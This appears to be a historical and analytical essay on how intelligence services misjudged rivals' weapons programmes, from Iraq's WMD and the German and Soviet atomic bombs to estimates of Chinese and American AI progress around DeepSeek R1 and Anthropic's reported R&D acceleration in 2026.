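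The judgment about chemical weapons had a similar fault. In satellite pictures, analysts saw more tanker trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons, and they inferred that Iraq was moving more weapons. But the satellites had also been photographing the sites more often, which by itself would have produced more pictures of trucks.

Analysts also treated missing evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding something. Let *p* be the probability that Iraq had the weapons, and *m* the chance that a search would miss them if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

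*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

A fruitless search can never raise the probability that Iraq had weapons. If that probability starts at 80 percent and a search would miss existing weapons half the time, one fruitless search lowers it to 67 percent and a second, equally thorough one lowers it to 50. Even if Iraq could hide everything perfectly, finding nothing would leave the probability unchanged. The agencies could reasonably say that Iraq was good at hiding things, but not that finding nothing made them more certain it had weapons.

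The estimate included dissents, but some were easy for a busy reader to miss. On page 24, the agencies reported that Niger had planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. The State Department's bureau called such claims "highly dubious" in an annex on page 84. The commission was harsher about the president's daily intelligence briefings, which kept repeating the same thin evidence under alarming headlines and with fewer qualifications than the estimate.

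### From one error to the other

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts had thought Iraq was many years from a bomb. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment program that was much further along than the analysts had thought. Vice President Dick Cheney, who had been defense secretary at the time, recalled this in an August 2002 speech and said Saddam had been perhaps a year away from a bomb. The agencies cited the same discoveries in their estimate as proof of how much Iraq could hide.

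They also wrote it while Congress was holding hearings on their failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. An analyst who underestimated Iraq a second time could expect harsh criticism, while few people in Washington were complaining about overestimates.

These two failures should have had different effects. The discoveries of 1991 showed that a search of Iraq could miss a great deal, which was a reason to give less weight to searches there that found nothing. The September 11 attacks, carried out by another enemy, were not evidence about Iraq's stockpiles, but they did make leaders think a missed threat would do more harm. Leaders who think that can sensibly act on a lower probability. But if analysts have already raised the probability because they fear missing a threat, the leaders count the same fear twice. Soviet leaders had something like this problem with RYAN, which they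 had built to make sure they never again missed an attack as they had in 1941.

### A reasonable inference, stated too firmly

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the estimate's main conclusion was the most reasonable inference from the evidence. Saddam had owned and used such weapons, had obstructed inspectors, and had endured years of ruinous sanctions when he could apparently have ended them by proving that he had disarmed. Jervis thought better analysts would have reached the same conclusion with much less confidence, and would have told readers that it was based mostly on Saddam's past behavior, with little recent evidence.

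An official who worked on the estimate, quoted by ProCon, went further and said the agencies "were on solid ground" in how they reached their judgments. Their reliance on Curveball makes that hard to accept. Jervis's argument is stronger, but it does not excuse the mistake about the tubes, since the government's own centrifuge experts had given a better answer. It also fits October 2002 better than March 2003. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding the stockpiles. On March 7, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that the documents behind the Niger story were forgeries. By then the case for inferring that Iraq had the weapons was weaker, but the agencies did not revise their estimate.

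A more cautious estimate might not have stopped the war. It might have made no difference to Cheney, whose "one percent doctrine" treated even a small chance of some dangers as a certainty. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer responsible for the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. The sequence of events supports him, since it was Congress that asked for the estimate, and only after the administration had begun arguing for war.

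The estimate itself also contained arguments for waiting rather than invading. The agencies thought Iraq was, for the time being, avoiding attacks on the United States for fear of giving it a stronger reason for war. They judged that Saddam would probably try to attack American soil if he believed an invasion was about to destroy his regime. They also thought an Iraqi bomb was probably at least five years away unless Iraq obtained fissile material abroad.

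Still, the administration based its case for war mainly on Iraq's weapons, and Congress authorized the war ten days after the agencies finished the estimate. The estimate probably did more to win support for the war than to persuade the president.

Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that between 550,000 and 580,000 people had died in the wars in Iraq and Syria since 2003. Iraq Body Count, which includes only documented deaths, has recorded roughly 200,000 Iraqi civilians killed by violence. About 4,500 American troops died in Iraq. The Brown researchers put American spending on both wars at about $1.8 trillion, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care until 2050. These totals include the later war against the Islamic State, so not all of the deaths and spending resulted directly from the invasion.

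In 2007 Israel asked Bush to bomb a building in the Syrian desert that it had identified as a nuclear reactor. American analysts were highly confident that it was a reactor, but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program because they had found no plant for turning the reactor's fuel into bomb material. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would say it was a weapons program. Israel destroyed the building that September, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded that it had very likely been a reactor.

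## The German and Soviet atomic bombs, 1939–49: opposite errors about a secret project

In 2007, American analysts could tell that a building in the Syrian desert was a reactor, but not whether Syria was making a bomb. Governments had faced the same difficulty between 1939 and 1949, when they overestimated Germany's atomic program and underestimated the Soviet Union's. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, although German officials had decided by mid-1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. After the war, American analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but Soviet scientists tested it on August 29, 1949.

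A secret technical project is harder to warn of than an attack. An army planning an attack has a date that a spy may learn, even if it changes, as Hitler's did in 1941. Scientists in a weapons laboratory do not know when they will solve the problems that stand between them and a weapon. The materials also have other uses. Uranium had long been used to color glass and pottery, and a research reactor makes some plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, whether or not anyone wants it. There may not even be a plan to steal, because a country's own leaders may not know whether they want nuclear weapons, or how fast, as Alexander Bollfrass, a scholar of nuclear intelligence, writes in Good Authority.

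### The German program and the raids in Norway

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Refugee physicists in Britain and America knew how able their former German colleagues were and saw that a bomb might follow. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. He pointed out that Germany had reportedly stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. Neither proved that Germany had a weapons project, but the German army started a uranium program within weeks.

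Early in 1942 the German army's ordnance office concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who chose to pay for modest reactor research. The same month, Roosevelt approved an industrial program, which became the Manhattan Project. Both governments were considering an expensive and uncertain weapon, but the Americans also feared that Germany was ahead, while German scientists mostly assumed that they were ahead themselves.

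The Allies continued to worry, partly because Germany wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that slows the neutrons in a reactor. The main source was a plant at Vemork in southern Norway, which Germany had occupied in 1940. In November 1942 two British gliders carrying soldiers to attack the plant crashed, as did one of the aircraft towing them. All 41 men aboard the three aircraft died, some of them executed by the Germans. Norwegian commandos destroyed the heavy-water equipment in February 1943 without killing anyone, but the Germans were producing again within months. American bombers attacked that November and killed about twenty Norwegian civilians. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing eighteen people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

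Germany had no bomb program to stop, so these deaths did not prevent a German bomb. But whether the attacks were reasonable depends on what the Allies could have known. Roughly eighty people died in the attacks, and the bomb that the United States later dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000. Counting only lives, the attacks were worth making if they reduced the chance of one such bomb on an Allied city by more than about one in nine hundred. If a leader thought there was a one in twenty chance that Germany had a serious program, and a one in twenty chance that losing the heavy water would stop it, the attacks would lower the risk by one in four hundred, well above that threshold.

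This calculation is more favorable to the commando raid than to the bombing, which killed civilians and mostly missed the heavy-water equipment. It also leaves out the risk of provoking the rival, which was small because the countries were already at war. In June 1941, Stalin had to consider whether a response would bring on a war with Germany, and a government that sabotaged a rival's laboratory in peacetime would also have to consider whether it might start a war.

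The Allies settled the question only when they reached the German scientists' papers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the files of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had neither a bomb nor a working reactor.

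The historian Vince Houghton considers the American intelligence effort against Germany a success, unlike the later failure to estimate Soviet progress. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton attributes the difference to Groves's central control of the effort against Germany. That may have helped, but the Allies could also follow an army into German laboratories, which no American could do in the Soviet Union. Even with that access, Alsos did not learn until late 1944 what Speer had decided in 1942.

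By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb that had started it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had no program, but his colleagues stayed. The United States used the bomb against Japan, and Stalin responded by ordering an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb.

### The estimate of the first Soviet bomb

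American guesses about when the Soviet Union would build a bomb varied widely. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves predicted it would take twenty years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement. The CIA's analysts did better than either. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates over three years.

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
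|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 to August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts' estimates became more precise but less accurate over time. The July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date a bomb was "remotely possible". The analysts last repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. A president relying on it that day would have thought he had at least ten months, and probably almost four years, to stop the Soviet program before its first bomb.

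American and British aircraft detected the test by catching radioactive dust in paper filters. An American weather plane collected the first sample on September 3. On September 9, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that the most likely cause was an "atomic explosion on the continent of Asia" (Burr 2019). According to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials still did not believe it, or did not want to, and their colleagues had to produce more evidence. Truman announced the explosion on September 23.

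The flights existed because officials such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, adds that the Americans had not yet combined air sampling with seismic and acoustic detection. Even a perfect system would have detected a bomb only after it exploded, so it could have ended doubt about the Soviet program within days but given no warning.

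### Why the date was wrong

The usual explanation is mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival will act as you would. The CIA's analysts did use the American project as a template. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The United States took 31 months to get from that point to its first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

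But this template was fairly accurate. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on December 25, 1946, and tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts had the right interval but started counting about five months too late. Most of the error in the final estimate came afterwards, when they decided that the Soviets would be much slower than the Americans and moved the most probable date to 1953.

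They did so mainly because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet miners often worked ore that contained one or two percent. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment. Analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and concluded that the shortage would outweigh any help from captured German scientists or espionage. British intelligence reasoned similarly and forecast a bomb by January 1951. By 1946, however, the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

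The analysts had indirect evidence that the reserves were larger than they thought. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported from December 1946 that his plant was making extremely pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for that much calcium. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's figures, and his shipping documents later showed calcium on its way to a known uranium plant near Moscow. The quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts replied that the reserves they had estimated could not support a project of that size, and they did not change their estimate.

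They treated the conflict as a reason to doubt the calcium evidence, but it was also a reason to doubt the geology. Suppose they had been 90 percent sure that Soviet reserves were small. Suppose, too, that Moscow would order that much calcium half the time if it had plenty of ore, and one time in twenty if it did not. Once the calcium reports arrived, the probability of small reserves should have fallen to

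(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 47 percent.

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the problem, blamed hubris for the failure to use the calcium reports. Steury suggests that analysts trained as physicists and engineers were not used to relying on spies' reports. The subject also got little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb, although the office existed partly to prevent another Pearl Harbor by combining what different agencies knew.

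The analysts were most wrong about espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. In July 1950, four months after a British court convicted Fuchs, the CIA still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. The Soviets also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began.

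By the summer of 1949 the United States had better evidence, but it suggested the wrong method. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, wrote that the July estimate was the first backed by "positive reliable intelligence"; earlier ones had been educated guesses. The new intelligence included definite proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water. Arneson wrote that if the Soviets relied only on heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He had not heard even low-grade rumors that they had suitable graphite, an alternative to heavy water for slowing neutrons, though he did not rule out a graphite reactor. In fact, a graphite reactor had been making plutonium in the Urals for about a year.

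Arneson also had evidence of a finished chemical plant that seemed designed to extract plutonium, which suggested the Soviets might already have some to extract. He considered that the evidence might be misleading, or that the Soviets had built the plant early, "as we did during the war". Mirror-imaging did harm here because it supplied an innocent explanation for one of the best signs that a bomb was close. Heavy water misled the Allies in opposite directions about the two countries. It had made Germany's small research effort look like a possible bomb program, and it drew attention away from the faster route in the Soviet case.

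Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the Soviet test came at least five years earlier than estimated, but it came a little under four years before the date the estimates gave as most probable. The consequences of the error are harder to judge. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the test among the influences that pushed the United States toward thermonuclear weapons. An accurate estimate might have started the debate over those weapons sooner, and it might also have strengthened calls to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

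### The record of later estimates

The German and Soviet errors went in opposite directions, and scholars disagree about which is more common. In 2014, the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a study of American estimates of foreign nuclear programs. An apparent early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that overestimates were much more frequent than underestimates or correct estimates. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that in Montgomery's 2010 count, nine of the 16 cases were overestimates, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

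Montgomery's main explanation is that existing policy distorts analysis. For example, American warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened, and he doubted the claim that it was enriching uranium. A few months after Koch's article, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The discovery does not prove that the earlier warnings were right when analysts gave them, but it makes North Korea a poor example of exaggeration. The Soviet estimate was too low, but it fits the explanation better than one might expect, because American policy was to deny the Soviets uranium and equipment, and the analysts assumed that the policy was working.

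Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculated that British and American estimates of nuclear programs during the Cold War were right well over 90 percent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of those Miller could test were correct. Accuracy improved over the period, which he attributes to learning from early mistakes.

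These studies count different things. Montgomery gave one verdict to each country that had tried to get a bomb, while Miller and Bollfrass scored separate assessments, including some of countries that never built one. Assessors can get a high score by repeatedly saying that such countries will not build a bomb, much as Zeira's blue parrot did by predicting peace. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* finds that most forecasts expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did. Forecasters may have overestimated how many countries would commit themselves to a bomb and underestimated some that did. The Soviet Union and pre-1991 Iraq fit this pattern, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

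In 1974 Western intelligence misjudged India's intentions. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. The three services usually described existing facilities correctly but were much worse at predicting what the governments would do with them, and collecting more intelligence about intentions did not reliably improve the predictions. In 1969 British intelligence had promised six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer warning of a full-scale underground test. When India exploded a device underground in 1974 and called it peaceful, neither British nor American intelligence had given warning. An American review found that each group of collectors had assumed "the other guy" was responsible for getting the evidence, as the Army and Navy had in Hawaii in 1941.

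### What carries over to AI

An AI project has no date of attack either, and its managers may know even less about their progress than the builders of the bomb did. Physicists could define success as an explosive chain reaction. Developers usually learn what a new AI system can do only by training and testing it, and they have no agreed test for superintelligence. A rival's intelligence service could read every document in the laboratory and still not know whether the next system would be superintelligent, because the developers would not know themselves.

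The inputs of an AI program are easier to see than those of the Soviet bomb program but harder to interpret. The Soviets built their reactors deep inside a closed country, years before spy satellites, whereas large datacenters need vast amounts of electricity and can be photographed from space. The Bitterfeld calcium was valuable evidence because it had only one plausible use in such quantities, but a company can use a datacenter full of AI chips to serve customers or to train a dangerous system. Governments that restrict a rival's chips may also repeat the mistake about uranium by assuming that a shortage determines how fast the rival advances. DeepSeek trained R1 despite American export controls, and the model's performance should make governments cautious about that assumption.

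Espionage could save an AI project more time than it saved the Soviets. Even with Fuchs's description, Soviet engineers had to build reactors and extract plutonium before they had a bomb. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the finished system and needs only enough chips to run it. A correct estimate of a rival's progress could therefore become years out of date within days.

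An air filter could not detect a rival's AI, because software leaves no fissile material and makes no explosion. The Modern War Institute expects governments to recognize superintelligence gradually and late, if they can agree on it at all. A sudden halt in publication may be more useful evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His inference worked because almost all the leading researchers had stopped publishing at once. AI companies already keep many results secret for commercial reasons, so a halt by one of them would be much weaker evidence.

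Bollfrass found that intelligence services judged large and complex nuclear programs less accurately, particularly those that also produced energy, and that strict international inspections improved the estimates. Both findings are relevant to AI, which has far more civilian uses than nuclear power. Inspectors at a reactor can weigh the fuel to check whether any is missing, but at a datacenter they would have to find out what the chips had been computing.

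## DeepSeek and after: what can be known about a rival's AI progress

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. On several tests of mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading model of the same kind. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone could download and run it. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17 percent of its market value, nearly $600 billion, because investors doubted that AI companies would need so many expensive chips. No company had ever lost so much in one day on the American stock market. President Trump said R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

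### A surprise that DeepSeek had published in advance

American analysts in the 1940s had to infer Soviet nuclear progress from shipments of calcium, whereas DeepSeek described most of its work in public papers.

| Date | What DeepSeek published | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2, with a paper on its design | A large model could be much cheaper to run; Chinese competitors cut their prices within weeks |
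| November 20, 2024 | A preview of R1 | DeepSeek was close to OpenAI's o1-preview on some mathematics tests, ten weeks after OpenAI released it |
| December 26, 2024 | V3, with its weights and a technical report | DeepSeek had a general model near the American leaders, and had trained it cheaply |
| January 20, 2025 | R1, with its weights and a paper on the method | DeepSeek had turned V3 into a strong reasoning model |

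The low training cost that alarmed investors in late January had been public since December. In Langan Riekhof and Lin's classification, this was mainly a surprise of timing, since American officials expected Chinese models to improve but not so soon. Meyer and Otto's distinction between signs and warnings also helps explain the surprise. DeepSeek's papers were signs, but few people with access to ministers or fund managers had explained the papers to them. Many people learned about DeepSeek only when its free app reached the top of Apple's American download chart.

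The papers look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Chinese companies released dozens of models in 2024 and claimed that many of them matched a leading American model on some test. An official who had issued a warning after each claim would have been wrong most of the time. But the preview of R1 and the report on V3 were better evidence than a claim alone, because outsiders could try the models. DeepSeek also wanted the attention, so R1 was an easy case for anyone trying to follow a rival's progress.

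### What the training cost left out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

According to the V3 technical report, DeepSeek's published training cost covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out the cost of buying chips and paying staff. In September 2025 the company reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and had access to some 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The estimate relied on industry sources, and outsiders could not check it.

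Both figures could be right, because one is the cost of a single run and the other the cost of a whole company's equipment. Many commentators compared DeepSeek's run with the total budgets of American companies and concluded that China had found a way to build AI for almost nothing. In late January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, offered a fairer comparison, writing that one of his company's models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. By that measure DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, roughly what he would have expected given how fast costs were falling. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter chip controls, but his argument did not depend on doubting DeepSeek's figure.

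### Chips, copying and quality

American officials and companies have since disputed DeepSeek's account of how it got its results, including which chips it used. DeepSeek said it had used H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 American export rules and could legally sell to China until late 2023. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which claimed that the company ran on tens of thousands of restricted chips. That June an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large numbers of the banned H100. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

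The second dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The House committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected contained many of them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. American accusations have continued, and ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the accusers.

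Forecasts of Chinese progress depend partly on whether the accusations are true. A company that depends on distillation can follow closely, but it will struggle to overtake the models it copies, and it will fall behind if their owners stop releasing them. A company that made the same progress through its own research could pull ahead without warning. DeepSeek's benchmark scores are therefore a more worrying sign of future progress if its account of its own work is right.

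Outsiders had firmer evidence about quality because they could run the models, whereas American analysts could not test Soviet bombs. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models against American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better overall, with the largest gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model completed over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The Commerce Department promotes American technology, but other laboratories can repeat CAISI's tests because the weights are public.

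### Washington's response and reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licenses for sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with tighter rules. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in December it agreed to license the H200, which is several times more powerful. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan told The New York Times, "This decision is nuts," as quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. Washington has since allowed some sales of the H200 to China under license, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

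People who wanted to relax the chip controls could say R1 had shown they didn't work, while those who wanted to keep them could quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. Brookings' commentary argues that critics of the H200 decision are right only if superintelligence is close, and that progress seemed to have leveled off. Some observers found that judgment reasonable at the time, but by late 2026 there was considerable evidence against it, most of it from inside one American company.

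### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, found in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The two estimates are compatible because the first group includes American open models, such as Meta's, while the second includes only Chinese models. Both depend on benchmark scores, so they would not reflect a lead in anything the benchmarks do not cover.

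Other estimates cover different things. The UK AI Security Institute's figure covers only cyber tasks, and a model that is nearly as good as another at hacking may be much worse at research. The annual threat assessment that American intelligence agencies published in March 2026 assesses China's aims and its standing as a competitor, which a reader cannot convert into an estimate in months.

Chinese researchers have been less optimistic about their country's progress than benchmark results might suggest. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a discussion held in Beijing in January. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said that China's success with open models might hide a widening gap. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese teams could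 usually reproduce a method within months once someone had shown that it worked, but that too few people would risk trying something new. All three were competing for money and chips, so they had some reason to emphasize what they lacked. If Yao is right, though, Washington should expect that China is more likely to catch up quickly after an American breakthrough than to make its own.

All the numerical estimates share a weakness, which is that they time models by when the public can use them. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, a month before DeepSeek released R1, but had not yet released it. Let *L* be the gap between the release dates of two comparable models, *a* the time the American company kept its model private after finishing it, and *c* the time the Chinese company did so. The gap between the dates on which they finished is

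*L* + *a* − *c*.

Suppose *L*, the lag between the two releases, is seven months. If the American company waited four months to release its model and the Chinese company waited one, the real gap is ten months. If the Chinese company waited eight months instead, the real gap is three. An analyst who sees only the release dates cannot tell these cases apart.

The error could soon grow if American companies keep their best models private, because Chinese models will then seem to catch up with the public frontier even while the real gap widens. The Korean OhmyNews article *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까* relays an Axios report from November 2026 in which unnamed people at OpenAI and Anthropic called some models too risky to release.

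### What Beijing can see of American progress

A Chinese analyst has much more to read than an American one. American companies publish test results, long safety reports and essays by their chief executives, and their employees argue in public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or access inside them. If that is right, Beijing may also know about unreleased models. But the claim is an inference, made in a paper that urges tighter security for the laboratories. Even a well-placed spy might not learn whether recursive self-improvement had begun, because people inside the companies disagree about it.

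In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Anthropic said the same month that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Those figures came from ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

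These claims are easy to misread as measures of speed. Suppose Claude's 26 percent once took 26 percent of the researchers' time and now takes none, and nothing else has changed. Research would then go 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. It could go faster if Claude also helped with the other 74 percent, or slower if Claude's work needed much checking. Anthropic reported that month in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that its pace had not undergone a sustained doubling.

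Newer evidence changed the estimate within weeks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with the company's permission. It examined internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change and thought most of it was due to AI.

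Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. In one year, a rate of 1.1 would produce about 13 months of progress at the old pace, and a rate of 2.9 nearly three years. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than open-ended research. Employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but if that were true of the whole company, its progress should have been much faster than METR found.

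In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that even METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration. He adds that Anthropic's system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is compatible with its finding no doubling. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. METR had reached a milder conclusion about earlier models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

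Unreleased models account for much of this disagreement. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one of them in July and had not released it when METR published in November. Thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. A Chinese analyst working from public scores could therefore have followed every release and still missed the acceleration.

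Beijing could learn of Anthropic's speed-up from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could not see much of the evidence for it. The researchers disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster. Deterrence faces the same dilemma, because the details that might reassure a rival that a project is not dangerous could also help the rival build its own. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction already argue that deterrence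 would fail because states cannot observe each other's progress well enough.

The public evidence is also noisy. In November a mathematician at Anthropic said he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that nobody had verified it. Days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. A foreign analyst would have to decide whether these claims were observations, sales talk or sincere mistakes.

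Some Chinese readers have taken the companies' claims at face value. *余华莘：人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026), a column on human survival and advanced AI on the Chinese site Sina Finance, treats Anthropic's claim that Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's merged code as a sign that an early form of recursive self-improvement has appeared. The column dates the figure to 2025, but Anthropic gave it for May 2026. A reader who relied on the wrong date would think American progress was further ahead than it was. Writing code is only part of research, so the figure does not show that Claude was choosing what to build.

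### How Beijing reads the danger

Chen Yixin, who heads China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, published an unusually detailed article on AI on September 13, 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes the six risks he identified: threats to the Party's political control, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, algorithms that make government decisions, and AI in war. He put political control first. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

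Chen's article appeared a day after Amodei had called for slower AI development, but it did not mention his proposal, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Chen was concerned mainly with what foreign states could do with AI. Cowhig's *2026* (2026) translates him as calling AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), took the article as a red line that Beijing had drawn before talks with Washington. If he is right, the article is better evidence of what Beijing wanted Americans to hear than of what its intelligence reports contain.

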